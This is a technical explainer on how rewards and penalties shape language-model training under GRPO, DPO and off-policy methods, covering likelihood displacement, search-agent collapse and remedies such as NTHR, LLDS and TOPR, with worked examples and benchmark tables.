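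Tang and colleagues used AdamW, an optimiser that divides each parameter's update by the typical size of its recent gradients. Doubling the weights on both rewards and penalties therefore changes very little, which fits their finding that only the ratio mattered. Noise also increases that typical size, so if rewards and penalties have the same average gradient but one is much noisier, the optimiser moves more slowly along the average for the noisier one.

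One-sided training also differs from GRPO in the data it uses. Training with penalties alone uses groups in which every answer is wrong, which give GRPO no signal, and *Know What You Know* (2026) adds a fixed penalty of −1 for these groups. On problems that the model almost never solves, $p$ hardly changes with the parameters, so the average update from the penalties is close to zero and the updates are mostly noise. This extra data may explain some of the advantage of penalties at high $k$ and some of the garbled text.

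Another possible cause is the length of answers. The loss that Zhu and colleagues give averages each answer's contribution over its tokens, so a short right answer gets a stronger push per token than a long one, and a short wrong answer gets a stronger penalty. Rewards would then favour short answers and penalties would favour long ones, even with perfect averages. Tang and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues both observed this pattern, but DAPO weights tokens differently, so averaging over tokens can't be the whole explanation.

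| Possible cause | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Too few samples | Chung and colleagues isolated it in bandits; the language-model studies here did not vary it by itself |
| Reused samples and clipping | Measured together, as a change in direction of about 47°; not measured separately for rewards and penalties |
| Optimiser | Not tested |
| Dropped or extra data | Not separated from the effect of the sign |
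| Averaging over length | Not tested |
| Rounding and software differences | Measured; penalties make the mismatch larger |

The last row concerns a mismatch between generating answers and computing updates. Most training systems use a different program for each, and the two programs assign slightly different probabilities to the same text, so even a new sample doesn't come from exactly the model that the update assumes. Tang and colleagues found that learning from wrong answers widened this gap, and that giving them more weight widened it further. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) found in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* that numerical precision significantly affects how entropy changes during training.

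A fairly simple, direct test of the sampling explanation would be to train on rewards alone and on penalties alone with 8, 64 and 512 answers per prompt, using one update per batch and no clipping. If the gap between the two closed as the number of answers per prompt grew, sampling noise would be the main cause.

### How much depends on the starting model

Penalties alone rely on the model already having a good second choice. In the three-token example, the right token had a probability of 0.3, and penalising the common mistake raised it to 0.44. If the right token starts at 0.001 and the other wrong token at 0.399, the same penalty leaves the right token at 0.001 and raises the other wrong one to about 0.6. A reward can raise the right token's probability more than fourfold in one step, but the model has to sample that token first, which happens once in a thousand tries, so neither signal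 helps much with an answer the model almost never gives.

Zhu and colleagues therefore recommend their variant for models with strong prior knowledge, such as Qwen. But Qwen models may be a special case. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), citing earlier work, notes that they improve even when the reward is unrelated to correctness. If almost any reward makes a model better at mathematics, a gain from penalties alone is weak evidence that the model learned anything from them.

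Zhu and colleagues, Tang and colleagues, and Zeng and colleagues trained only Qwen models and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen. The strongest evidence from outside the Qwen family comes from Decugis and colleagues, who trained Meta's 32-billion-parameter Code World Model and a Qwen model on programming problems. They report that extra weight on successes lowers entropy, while extra weight on failures speeds up early learning and then causes a decline.

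Chance also affects the outcome. *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (2026) describes two runs with identical settings that gave more weight to failures than to successes. One stayed fairly stable to the end, but the other collapsed after about 78 steps, and the number of problems it couldn't solve at all kept rising. A single stable run is therefore not enough to show that the method is safe.

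## When penalising a bad answer also lowers good ones

When a penalty makes one answer less likely, some others must become more likely, but those may not be good ones. In the three-token example, penalising a rare mistake made the right token less likely, even though each token had its own score. A language model computes the scores for all its answers with the same parameters, so an update aimed at one answer also changes the scores of others.

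A simplified last layer shows how penalising a bad answer can also lower good ones. The network turns the prompt into a list of numbers, called a hidden embedding, and each token has its own list. A token's score is the inner product of the two lists. Suppose each list has two entries, one for agreement and one for references to time. "Yes" is (1, 0), "No" is (−1, 0) and "Never" is (−1.5, 1).

A trainer wants the model to prefer "No" to "Never". With the token lists held fixed, the quickest way to widen the gap between their scores is to move the hidden embedding in the direction of the "No" list minus the "Never" list, which is (0.5, −1). Adding this difference to the embedding once lowers the score of "Never" by 1.75, but it also lowers "No" by 0.5 and raises "Yes" by 0.5.

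| | No | Never | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 80% | 5% | 15% |
| After two units of movement | 42% | 0.2% | 58% |

As the trainer wanted, the model is now 195 times as likely to answer "No" as "Never", up from 16 times, but its most likely answer is "Yes". "Never" is a stronger form of "No", so training the model away from "Never" also moves it towards agreement. If each token had an independent score, the same training could only have made "No" more likely.

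### A loss that measures only the gap

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers. Ordinary RLHF maximises a reward model's scores minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the reward model. For any reward $r$, the policy that best balances reward against the penalty is

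$$\pi(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, β is the strength of the penalty, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ cheaply, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. Let $\Delta_w$ and $\Delta_l$ be the amounts by which the log-probabilities of the preferred and the rejected answer have changed since training began. What remains is the loss

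$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_w-\Delta_l)\big)$$

Its gradient pushes the preferred answer up and the rejected one down with equal weight, and the weight shrinks as the gap between them grows. Rafailov and colleagues describe the two halves as increasing the likelihood of preferred answers and decreasing that of rejected ones. The loss doesn't require both to happen. Suppose β is 0.1 and two training runs start from the same model:

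| | Log-probability, preferred | Log-probability, rejected | Gap | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −10 | −12 | 2 | 0.69 |
| Run A | −14 | −30 | 16 | 0.22 |
| Run B | −8 | −24 | 16 | 0.22 |

In run A the preferred answer becomes about 55 times less likely, and in run B about 7 times more likely. The loss is the same in both because the gap between the preferred and rejected answers is the same. As before, comparisons have no zero point, so a pair shows which answer is better but not how likely either should be.

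We should expect some decline in the probability of preferred answers. If the designer has already trained the starting model to imitate these answers, and the model matches their distribution, it gives them the highest average log-probability that any model could. Any change to the model's distribution must lower that average. *MaPPO* (2025) attributes a version of this argument to later work by Rafailov and colleagues, who concluded that DPO inevitably makes preferred answers less likely. But the argument holds only when the match is close, and we can't tell from it which answers become more likely.

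### Where the probability goes

By 2024 several groups had noticed that training could make preferred answers less likely along with rejected ones. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) reports that Pal and colleagues attributed this to pairs of answers that differ by only a few words, and proposed adding a term to the loss to protect the preferred answer. Razin and colleagues named the effect *likelihood displacement*, and call it benign if the probability moves to equally good answers and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones. In a benign case, a refusal could become 55 times less likely because the model has switched to another polite refusal.

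To rule out complicated causes, they trained models on one prompt at a time, with answers of a single token. Each prompt contained a statement to agree or disagree with. These are three of their results, averaged over ten runs, with the preferred token at its lowest point in training:

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
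| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Other spellings of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Another form of "no", but also "Yes" |

The last two rows show the kind of catastrophic result we would expect from the two-entry example. When the tokens have similar meanings, the difference between their lists can point in almost any direction, including towards the opposite meaning.

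Razin and colleagues then tried to train two chat models to refuse more unsafe requests. Each model wrote two answers to every request, and a judge model marked refusals as preferred. If both answers were refusals, or neither was, a reward model's scores decided which was preferred. DPO lowered the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4% on the training prompts, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. Rates on held-out prompts fell similarly. Refusal was the only goal of the training, so a trade-off with helpfulness can't explain the drop. In over 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals, so training repeatedly pushed the models away from one refusal and towards a very similar one.

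Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, give a different account of where the probability goes. They proved that when a penalty acts on one token's score, the most likely of the other tokens always gains probability. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 80%, 15%, 4% and 1%, and training penalises the last with a step size of 1. The last token loses less than one percentage point, but the first gains about nine. Most of that gain comes from the two tokens in between, which fall to about 9% and 2%. This *squeezing effect*, as Ren and Sutherland call it, is strongest when one token already has most of the probability and the penalised token was already unlikely.

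DPO also rewards the preferred answer, but this doesn't cancel the squeeze. Once the two answers diverge, the model predicts each next token from different preceding text, so the reward and the penalty act on different sets of scores. Ren and Sutherland found that none of the varied answers they tracked became more likely during DPO. Later experiments in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) showed that the missing probability had moved to the model's single most likely sequence, which may be why models trained with DPO repeat themselves.

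This account predicts most trouble when other models or people wrote the answers, since the trained model would find them unlikely. (Failures from older versions of the same model raise related problems.) Razin and colleagues' results on refusals don't fit this prediction. The models they trained had written the pairs that caused displacement, while answers written by various other models and rated by people caused none. So a rejected answer can cause displacement either by being improbable or by resembling the preferred one, and avoiding one cause doesn't prevent the other.

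Displacement extends beyond the training examples and persists as training continues. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that preferred answers in held-out test data also lost probability. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026) tracked preferred answers that had become less likely in the first pass through the data. Under DPO, 99.63% of them kept losing probability in each of the next three passes. With an alternative loss that pushes an answer's probability back up more strongly the further it has fallen, only 4.21% did.

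### Correct steps inside wrong answers

Group-relative training learns from answers the model has just written rather than from fixed pairs. For a single prompt, the update averaged exactly over all possible answers points along $\nabla p$, where $p$ is the chance of a correct answer. A small step in that direction changes the average log-probability of right answers in proportion to $\lVert\nabla p\rVert^2/p$, which can't be negative. But training uses only a few samples, and individual right answers can still become less likely.

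Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, measured how often this happens. They sampled eight answers to each mathematics question and kept the questions with both right and wrong answers. For each question, they reset the model, made one GRPO update, and recorded how much the average log-probability of the right answers changed. With a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, right answers became less likely for a significant share of questions. With two Qwen models, right answers to many questions became only slightly more likely. Deng and colleagues call both outcomes *lazy likelihood displacement*.

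When the test was repeated with every negative advantage set to zero, right answers gained far more, several times as much on many questions. On some questions, though, they gained less without the penalties. Over a full training run of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, removing the penalties lowered the average benchmark score from 41.14 to 39.84.

On the questions with the smallest gains, the wrong answers were usually nearly right. In one example, the model had to count the odd primes below 30. The wrong answer listed the primes correctly, but its list of odd numbers stopped at 27, so it missed 29 and gave 8 instead of 9. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so training penalised the correct list of primes as strongly as the mistake. In another example, the answer was right but in the wrong format.

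Deng and colleagues derived how much a penalty on one token of a wrong answer affects the right answers. Up to the overall weight of the penalty, the harm is the sum, over all tokens in the right answers, of

$$\alpha\,\langle h^+, h^-\rangle, \qquad \alpha = \big\langle e_{y^+}-\pi^+,\; e_{y^-}-\pi^-\big\rangle$$

The hidden embeddings $h^+$ and $h^-$ represent the text before each token, and their inner product is large if the two passages are similar. In the second formula, $e_y$ is a list with a 1 for the token that appeared and 0 for all others, and $\pi$ is the model's predicted probabilities, so $e_y-\pi$ is its prediction error. With only two possible tokens and identical preceding text, α works out as follows:

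| Next token in the two answers | α | What the penalty does to the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Same token, predicted at 90% | 0.02 | Almost nothing |
| Same token, predicted at 30% | 0.98 | Makes it less likely |
| Different tokens, each predicted at 50% | −0.5 | Makes it more likely |

A penalty therefore helps at the point where the wrong answer makes its mistake. It does the most damage on correct steps that the right and wrong answers share and where the model's predictions are still uncertain. In the prime-counting example, the tokens with the highest harm scores included "odd", "prime" and "intersection".

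Their remedy, NTHR, computes this score for every token in a wrong answer and weakens the penalty on those above a threshold. When they removed the penalty from these tokens completely, the right answers gained more log-probability on every question in the single-update test. Removing it from the same number of random tokens helped only modestly. They then trained several models and averaged their scores over five mathematics benchmarks:

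| Model | GRPO | NTHR | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 11.72 | 12.66 | 0.94 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 26.96 | 28.48 | 1.52 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 41.14 | 41.94 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, harder training problems | 37.80 | 39.60 | 1.80 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 33.88 | 36.30 | 2.42 |

All five gains are small and rest on small tests. The 3B model gained 12.5 points on the AMC competition problems, but each problem is worth 2.5 points, so it solved only about five more. Its average over the other four benchmarks fell slightly. The evidence that NTHR limits the drop in the probability of correct answers is stronger than the evidence that it improves mathematical ability.

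### How search agents collapse

Larger effects appear in models that use a search engine. Such a model writes a query, reads the passages that come back, and either searches again or answers. In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) studied why GRPO training of these models so often fails. They derived two conditions under which penalising wrong answers can make right ones less likely: the wrong answers have low probability, which makes their prediction errors large, and their hidden embeddings resemble those of right answers.

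When search agents answer wrongly, they often take some of the same good steps as when they answer correctly. Asked who won the 2015 grand final of Australia's National Rugby League, a model sent almost the same query in two attempts and retrieved the same passages. It answered "North Queensland Cowboys" in one and "North Queensland" in the other, which the checker marked wrong. Training then penalised a good search along with the wrong answer. By step 140 of one run, about 60% of wrong answers began with a search that found the same documents as a right answer's. The retrieved passages also differ from text the model would write, and the more of them it reads, the less probability it gives to what it writes next.

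In that run, the log-probability of right answers hardly changed at first, then declined slowly between steps 60 and 120, while rewards rose throughout. After about step 120 it dropped sharply, the gradients exploded, and rewards then fell too. The researchers also repeated the single-update test at different stages. Between steps 120 and 140, right answers became less likely on more than half of the questions.

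In what has been called a death spiral, answers become less likely, which makes the errors on them grow, so the next penalties do more damage. Entropy rose sharply before the collapse, and the model began producing nonsense. This differs from the squeezing effect, which concentrates probability on one favoured output, so a designer can't assume that displacement will always make answers more repetitive.

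Their fix, LLDS, adds a penalty when training makes a good action less likely, where an action is one stretch of the model's own text between searches. For every response with an advantage of zero or more, LLDS compares each token's log-probability before and after an update. If the total for an action has fallen, LLDS penalises the tokens whose log-probability fell. Suppose the log-probabilities of an action's three tokens change by −0.5, +0.2 and +0.1. The total change is −0.2, so the penalty is 0.5 before weighting and averaging. If they change by −0.5, +0.4 and +0.3, the total has risen and there is no penalty.

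The scores below are the average share of exactly correct answers on seven question-answering benchmarks:

| Model | GRPO | With LLDS |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.312 | 0.360 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 0.336 | 0.441 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.350 | 0.480 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.396 | 0.483 |

The Qwen2.5-3B model still searched only once per question. Protecting its final answers less than its searches made it more likely to search again, and its score rose to 0.440. The GRPO scores come from an earlier study's best checkpoint before collapse. This is a fair choice, but it means the two columns come from different experiments.

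All four models collapsed within 300 steps under plain GRPO and trained stably with LLDS. For the 3B-Instruct model, an LLDS weight of 0.01 only delayed the collapse from about step 200 to step 220, while a weight of 0.2 prevented it.

This is good evidence that preserving the probability of good actions stabilises training, but weaker evidence that displacement starts the collapse, because LLDS also limits how far the model can move overall. A useful comparison would be a stronger ordinary penalty for moving away from the starting model, tuned as carefully as LLDS. PPO is also more stable than GRPO on these tasks, perhaps because its learned value estimates can give a good search a different advantage from the bad answer that follows it.

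### What to monitor

The training loss and the gap can both look healthy while good answers become less likely, and in the search agents the reward also looked healthy. A designer should therefore plot the log-probability of good answers separately from that of bad ones. It is best to use a fixed set of good answers to held-out prompts, because a changing set can hide a decline. In the search-agent study, Deng and colleagues also recommend watching for sudden rises in entropy and in the ratio of new to old probabilities. Plotting the log-probability of each action helps too, because an answer's total can look normal even when its first search is damaged.

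A falling log-probability curve doesn't show whether the displacement is benign, so the designer has to sample new answers and check them. In the refusal experiment, counting refusals every few hundred updates would have exposed the problem without anyone looking at log-probabilities.

### Choosing a remedy

The simplest remedy is to add a term to the loss that rewards the log-probability of the preferred answer with a constant weight. Razin and colleagues tested this for comparison. In the earlier example with β = 0.1, DPO pushes the preferred answer up and the other down with equal weight, which is 0.05 at the start and 0.02 once the gap has grown to 16. An added term with a weight of 0.05 makes the upward push twice as strong as the downward one at first and 3.5 times as strong later. It therefore protects the preferred answer most late in training, when its probability might otherwise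 keep falling. But it also makes the model imitate the preferred answer, even if that answer was only the better of two poor ones. The term that Pal and colleagues proposed partly avoids this because it acts only when the preferred answer is less likely than it was under the starting model. LLDS likewise acts only when a good action's probability falls.

Another option is to weaken the penalty. *ACPO* (2026), a method for models that handle images and text, multiplies the gradient on a rejected answer by a factor between 0 and 1, and *MaPPO* also reduces the penalty. Both methods weaken it across the whole answer, including the actual mistake. NTHR is more precise because it weakens the penalty only on tokens where it would make right answers less likely, but it needs several answers to the same prompt, including a right one.

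A designer can also remove the pairs that cause the trouble. Razin and colleagues score each pair by how similar its answers look to the model:

$$\Big\langle \sum_k h^+_k,\ \sum_{k} h^-_{k}\Big\rangle - \Big\lVert \sum_k h^+_k\Big\rVert^2$$

Each answer's sum adds up the hidden embeddings before each of its tokens. If the preferred answer's sum is (3, 0), a rejected answer with a sum of (3, 1) scores 0 and one with (1, 3) scores −6, so the first pair is riskier. When models were trained on groups of 512 pairs with different scores, a higher score always went with a larger loss of probability. The number of words in which two answers differ didn't predict the losses. Longer answers have larger sums, so the score was adjusted for length when used for filtering.

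In the refusal experiment, keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest adjusted scores made refusal rates rise instead of fall. The constant reward for preferred answers also prevented the drop but raised refusals less. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well as keeping 5%, but beyond that refusal rates fell again.

Discarding 85% of the data does little harm when most pairs compare two refusals and so contain no information about whether to refuse. It would do more harm in mathematics, where a nearly correct answer shows exactly which step to fix. Filtering also leaves the pairs with the most obvious mistakes, and *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) finds that such "easy negatives" cause squeezing in models that handle images and text. According to Deng and colleagues, Ren and Sutherland suggest handling these pairs by first training the model to imitate both the preferred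 and the rejected answers. The rejected answer is then no longer improbable when DPO starts to penalise it, so the penalty squeezes the other answers less.

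## Learning from failures produced by an older model

A rejected answer may be improbable under a model because it came from another source, or because the model has changed since generating it. Both kinds of answer are *off-policy* data, meaning that they come from a different policy than the one in training. Ideally, a trainer would sample new answers for every update and use them only once. This is slow, because running a program, browsing the web or asking a person for a judgement can take minutes or hours. Many systems therefore use some chips to generate answers with an older copy of the model while others train on those answers. Trainers also reuse old batches to save money, and they often train a small model on a larger one's answers.

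### Why old failures push too hard

With fresh samples, rewarding right answers and penalising wrong ones give the same average update. Let μ be the policy that wrote the samples and π the one in training. On old samples, the average update from penalties alone equals the update from rewards alone plus an extra term:

$$\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[\nabla\log\pi(y)\big]$$

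This term drives π further away from μ, and it is zero as long as the two policies are identical.

Suppose the three-token model wrote its answers when the common wrong token had a probability of 60%, the right one 30% and the rare wrong one 10%. After some training, the probabilities are 10%, 85% and 5%. These are the average changes to the three scores for a step of size 1:

| Samples and signal | Common wrong | Right | Rare wrong |
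|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh, either signal | −0.085 | +0.128 | −0.043 |
| Old, rewards alone | −0.030 | +0.045 | −0.015 |
| Old, penalties alone | −0.530 | +0.595 | −0.065 |

When a model trains on samples from an older model, rewards raise the right token's score about a third as much as they would with fresh samples, and penalties raise it almost five times as much. The common mistake makes up 60% of the old samples, but the current model makes it only 10% of the time.

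In this small example the excess only speeds things up. A language model's answers share parameters, so the same excess can also lower the probability of good answers, and it doesn't fade as the penalised answer becomes less likely. A rewarded answer's log-probability stops rising at zero, where its probability is 1, but a penalised answer's can fall without limit. Suppose a wrong answer had a probability of 0.2 when the model wrote it and has 0.002 now. A penalty lowers its score by one minus its probability, so the push has grown from 0.8 to 0.998. If a right answer instead rises from 0.2 to 0.998, the push on it shrinks from 0.8 to 0.002.

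The textbook correction multiplies each update by the *importance ratio* π(y)/μ(y). For the wrong answer, the ratio is 0.002/0.2 = 0.01, so the update shrinks a hundredfold. Fresh sampling would have the same effect on average, because the model now makes this mistake a hundredth as often. With exact ratios, rewards and penalties match again.

The ratio for a whole answer is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If each of 1,000 tokens has become 1% more likely, the ratio is about 21,000, and if each has become 1% less likely, it is about 0.00004. A few answers can then dominate a batch. PPO and GRPO avoid this by using a separate ratio for each token and clipping it. Clipping stops the penalties, but it also stops the learning once a sample has left the permitted range.

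### A separate limit for each sign

Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, correct only the wrong answers. Their method, TOPR, belongs to a family whose members differ in how they weight each sample:

| Method | Weight on a right answer | Weight on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating right answers only | 1 | 0 |
| Plain REINFORCE | 1 | 1 |
| Importance sampling | Ratio | Ratio |
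| Truncated importance sampling | Ratio, at most 1 | Ratio, at most 1 |
| TOPR | 1 | Ratio, at most 1 |

If the probabilities of a right answer and a wrong answer have both fallen from 0.2 under the older model to 0.002 under the current one, importance sampling gives each answer a weight of 0.01. That is sensible for the wrong answer, but it leaves the model almost no way to recover the right one. TOPR keeps the right answer's weight at 1.

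Two propositions support this design. The first splits the loss that plain REINFORCE minimises on old samples into parts. With a baseline $c$, and leaving out a constant, the loss is

$$R^+\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu^+\|\pi)\;-\;R^-\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu^-\|\pi)\;-\;c\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu\|\pi)$$

Here $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ are the old policy's rewarded and penalised answers, weighted by the size of their rewards, and $R^+$ and $R^-$ are the total amounts of reward and penalty. The first term pulls π towards the old successes. The second pushes it away from the old failures, and the loss can keep falling indefinitely as it does so. A negative baseline adds a pull towards everything the old policy wrote. To guarantee that this pull cancels the push, the designer has to lower the baseline to the smallest reward. With rewards of +1 and −1, wrong answers then have an advantage of zero, so the model learns nothing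 from them.

The second proposition is that TOPR's objective has an upper limit because the weight on a wrong answer can shrink to zero. When its ratio is at most 1, a wrong answer contributes minus that ratio to the objective, so the most it can contribute is zero, which happens when the model never gives that answer. If the designer sets a positive minimum for the weight, however small, the objective has no upper limit.

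#### The experiments

Le Roux and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on MATH. The model generated 16 solutions to each GSM8K problem and 32 to each MATH problem. The researchers then trained it on all of these solutions in one pass, without generating new ones. Right answers received a reward of +1 and wrong answers −1.

On GSM8K, plain REINFORCE improved at first and then collapsed. By the end, most of its solutions didn't state a final answer in the required form. PPO made little progress because most samples soon left its clip range. DPO did better, and TOPR did best. Removing all the wrong answers kept training stable but lowered accuracy substantially, so the old failures were useful.

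Truncating the ratio may matter less than TOPR's name implies, because it mainly protects against badly chosen settings. Under the standard settings, ordinary importance sampling, which doesn't truncate, performed as well as TOPR. Its gradients kept growing, but the training software capped them. Le Roux and colleagues then loosened that cap a hundredfold and used data with 60% wrong answers. TOPR still improved on the starting model, but ordinary importance sampling made it worse, raising the share of bad solutions from 12% to 31%.

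They also varied the balance between right and wrong answers. If a share $p$ of the data is right, a baseline of $c$ changes the effective share to

$$\tilde p = \frac{p\,(1-c)}{1+(1-2p)\,c}$$

When half the answers in the data are right, subtracting a baseline of 0.7 gives right answers a reward of 0.3 and wrong answers a reward of −1.7, so positive reward makes up 15% of the total magnitude (its effective share). Accuracy peaked at an effective share of 10% to 20%, whether 10% or 50% of the answers in the data were right.

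To choose the training data, Le Roux and colleagues sampled 64 attempts at each problem, kept only the first right answer, and filled the rest of the batch with random wrong ones. After several rounds on GSM8K, accuracy reached 79.6%, compared with 75.4% when they sampled evenly. The method helped less in the early rounds on MATH, where the model was seldom right and every correct answer was needed for training.

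### Lowering the baseline

Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, use plain REINFORCE without ratios and set its baseline $V$ slightly below the average reward. In a group with two right answers out of eight and rewards of ±1, the average is −0.5, so the advantages are +1.5 and −0.5. Lowering the baseline by 0.1 changes them to +1.6 and −0.4. This shifts weight from failures to successes, on the reasoning that a model has little to learn from mistakes it might no longer make.

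They worked out what happens if training on one fixed set of old samples continues forever. When each answer has its own score, the average update to the score of answer $y$ is proportional to

$$\mu(y)\,\big(r(y)-V\big)\;-\;\big(V^{\mu}-V\big)\,\pi(y)$$

where $V^\mu$ is the old policy's average reward. If the baseline is below that average, the second term holds back any answer that has become very likely. If the baseline equals the average, the second term vanishes, and each score goes on changing at the same rate however far the policy has moved. If it is above the average, the second term changes sign and strengthens whatever is already likely.

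Suppose the old policy gave a wrong answer half the time and two equally good right answers 30% and 20% of the time. With a reward of 1 for right and 0 for wrong, the average is 0.5, and the theorem gives these final policies:

| Baseline | Wrong answer | First right answer | Second right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 45% | 30% |
| 0 | 0% | 60% | 40% |
| 0.4 | 0% | 80% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

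Training with a very low baseline hardly improves on the old policy. As the baseline approaches the average reward, the model stops producing first the mistake and then the less common right answer.

Arnal and colleagues also proved that if the model writes new samples after each such round and the baseline stays below the average reward, that average never falls between rounds. Reaching the best possible answer requires a baseline below a second, lower threshold, because otherwise the model may discard a rare but excellent answer in the first round. In a 100-armed bandit where the old policy averaged 0.54, baselines of 0.525 and 0.54 led to a worse final policy than baselines of 0.5 or less.

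Both proofs are correct, although this one seems to contradict Le Roux and colleagues, who say that only a baseline as low as the smallest reward is sure to be stable. With a baseline between the smallest reward and the average, the probabilities converge, but some of the scores that determine them grow without limit. This is harmless in a table with one score per answer, but it could cause problems in a network, where the same parameters produce every score. The theorem is therefore encouraging but not conclusive for language models.

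The experiments with language models used versions of Llama and Qwen with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the copy that wrote the answers was up to 250 updates behind the model being trained. With Llama 8B, all seven runs that used the plain group average as the baseline collapsed, and lowering the baseline by 0.1 made training more stable. Among the lowered baselines, those closer to the average tended to give higher accuracy. Raising the baseline above the average made training collapse sooner.

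#### Which way the baseline moves

This method is best copied from the original paper, because two other papers describe its baseline differently. Decugis and colleagues write the baseline as the group average *plus* 0.01 and list the method among those that favour negative samples. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) says that the method reduces the baseline. The second description is right, since Arnal and colleagues recommend a shift of about −0.1. Following the first would move the baseline in the direction that made Arnal and colleagues' models collapse.

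*Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* also reports an independent test, in which the lowered baseline averaged 48.4 over seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 46.4 for GRPO. It scored 9 points higher than GRPO on MATH500 but 1 to 5 points lower on each of the three sets of AMC and AIME competition problems. Lowering the baseline may therefore hurt performance on hard problems, where right answers are rare, even though the average improved.

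### A pull towards the old policy

Lowering the baseline by δ adds the same small amount to the advantage of every answer, right or wrong. In a group of eight wrong answers, each advantage rises from 0 to +0.1, so training makes all eight slightly *more* likely. The method therefore trains the model to imitate whatever the old policy wrote, as well as to favour successes. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) interprets the shift this way, and the same interpretation also follows from the loss that Le Roux and colleagues derived.

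Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, turned this interpretation into a guarantee. They first asked when a model trained on old samples will stay at the best policy once it reaches it. Within a broad class of updates, they found only two ways to ensure this. One is to use importance ratios for whole answers, which are too noisy for long texts. The other is to combine a penalty for departing from a reference model, usually the starting model, with the right baseline, which the group average supplies.

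An example shows why the second way works. Suppose the starting model is right 25% of the time, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and the penalty for moving away from the starting model has a strength of 1. The best compromise between reward and penalty is to be right about 48% of the time. The right answer then earns 1 minus a penalty of 0.64 for having become more likely, and the wrong answer earns 0 plus a bonus of 0.36 for having become less likely. Both total 0.36, so both advantages are zero no matter which policy wrote the answers. If training on old failures makes the wrong answer too unlikely, its bonus grows and raises its probability again. Plain REINFORCE has no such bonus, so old failures can keep pushing the probability down.

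Cao and colleagues then added the lowered baseline, so their guarantee no longer requires the old data to cover everything that any policy under consideration might do. The trained model is now guaranteed to do nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well. Offline reinforcement learning calls this pessimism, because the learner treats whatever it has seen little of as unreliable. Raising all the rewards is the same as lowering the baseline, so the result fits the earlier finding by Sun and colleagues that adding a positive constant to every reward helps agents that learn from a fixed log.

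The guarantee doesn't quite apply to the method that Arnal and colleagues tested, which has no penalty for departing from a reference model. In the theory, the ideal shift is also inversely proportional to the square root of the number of prompts, so a hundred times as many prompts would call for a shift a tenth as large, and a constant of 0.1 is still a rule of thumb. The proof also assumes that the model's own words fully determine what comes next, which isn't true of an agent that talks to users or uses a search engine whose results change.

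### When nobody kept the old probabilities

An importance ratio requires the probability that the old model gave each token. The system has to store these probabilities, match them to the right version of the model, and handle small differences between the program that generates answers and the one that trains on them. In *ASymPO*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2026) try to use only the current model's probabilities.

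An answer's average negative log-probability per token, $S$, measures how unlikely the answer is under the current model. In plain REINFORCE, each answer adds its advantage times $S$ to the loss. The advantages in a group sum to zero, but if the wrong answers came from an older model and $S$ has grown large for them, the negative half of the loss outweighs the positive half. One proposed remedy multiplies every negative advantage by 0.2. Another, ASymPO, divides each answer's contribution by its current $S$, so the two halves of the loss balance exactly. It treats that divisor as a constant when computing the gradient.

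These are average accuracies over six mathematics benchmarks, in per cent, with eight answers per problem:

| Model | GRPO, with old probabilities | Negatives × 0.2 | ASymPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 37.45 | 36.41 | 36.98 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 30.84 | 29.61 | 31.70 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.52 | 45.45 | 45.07 |

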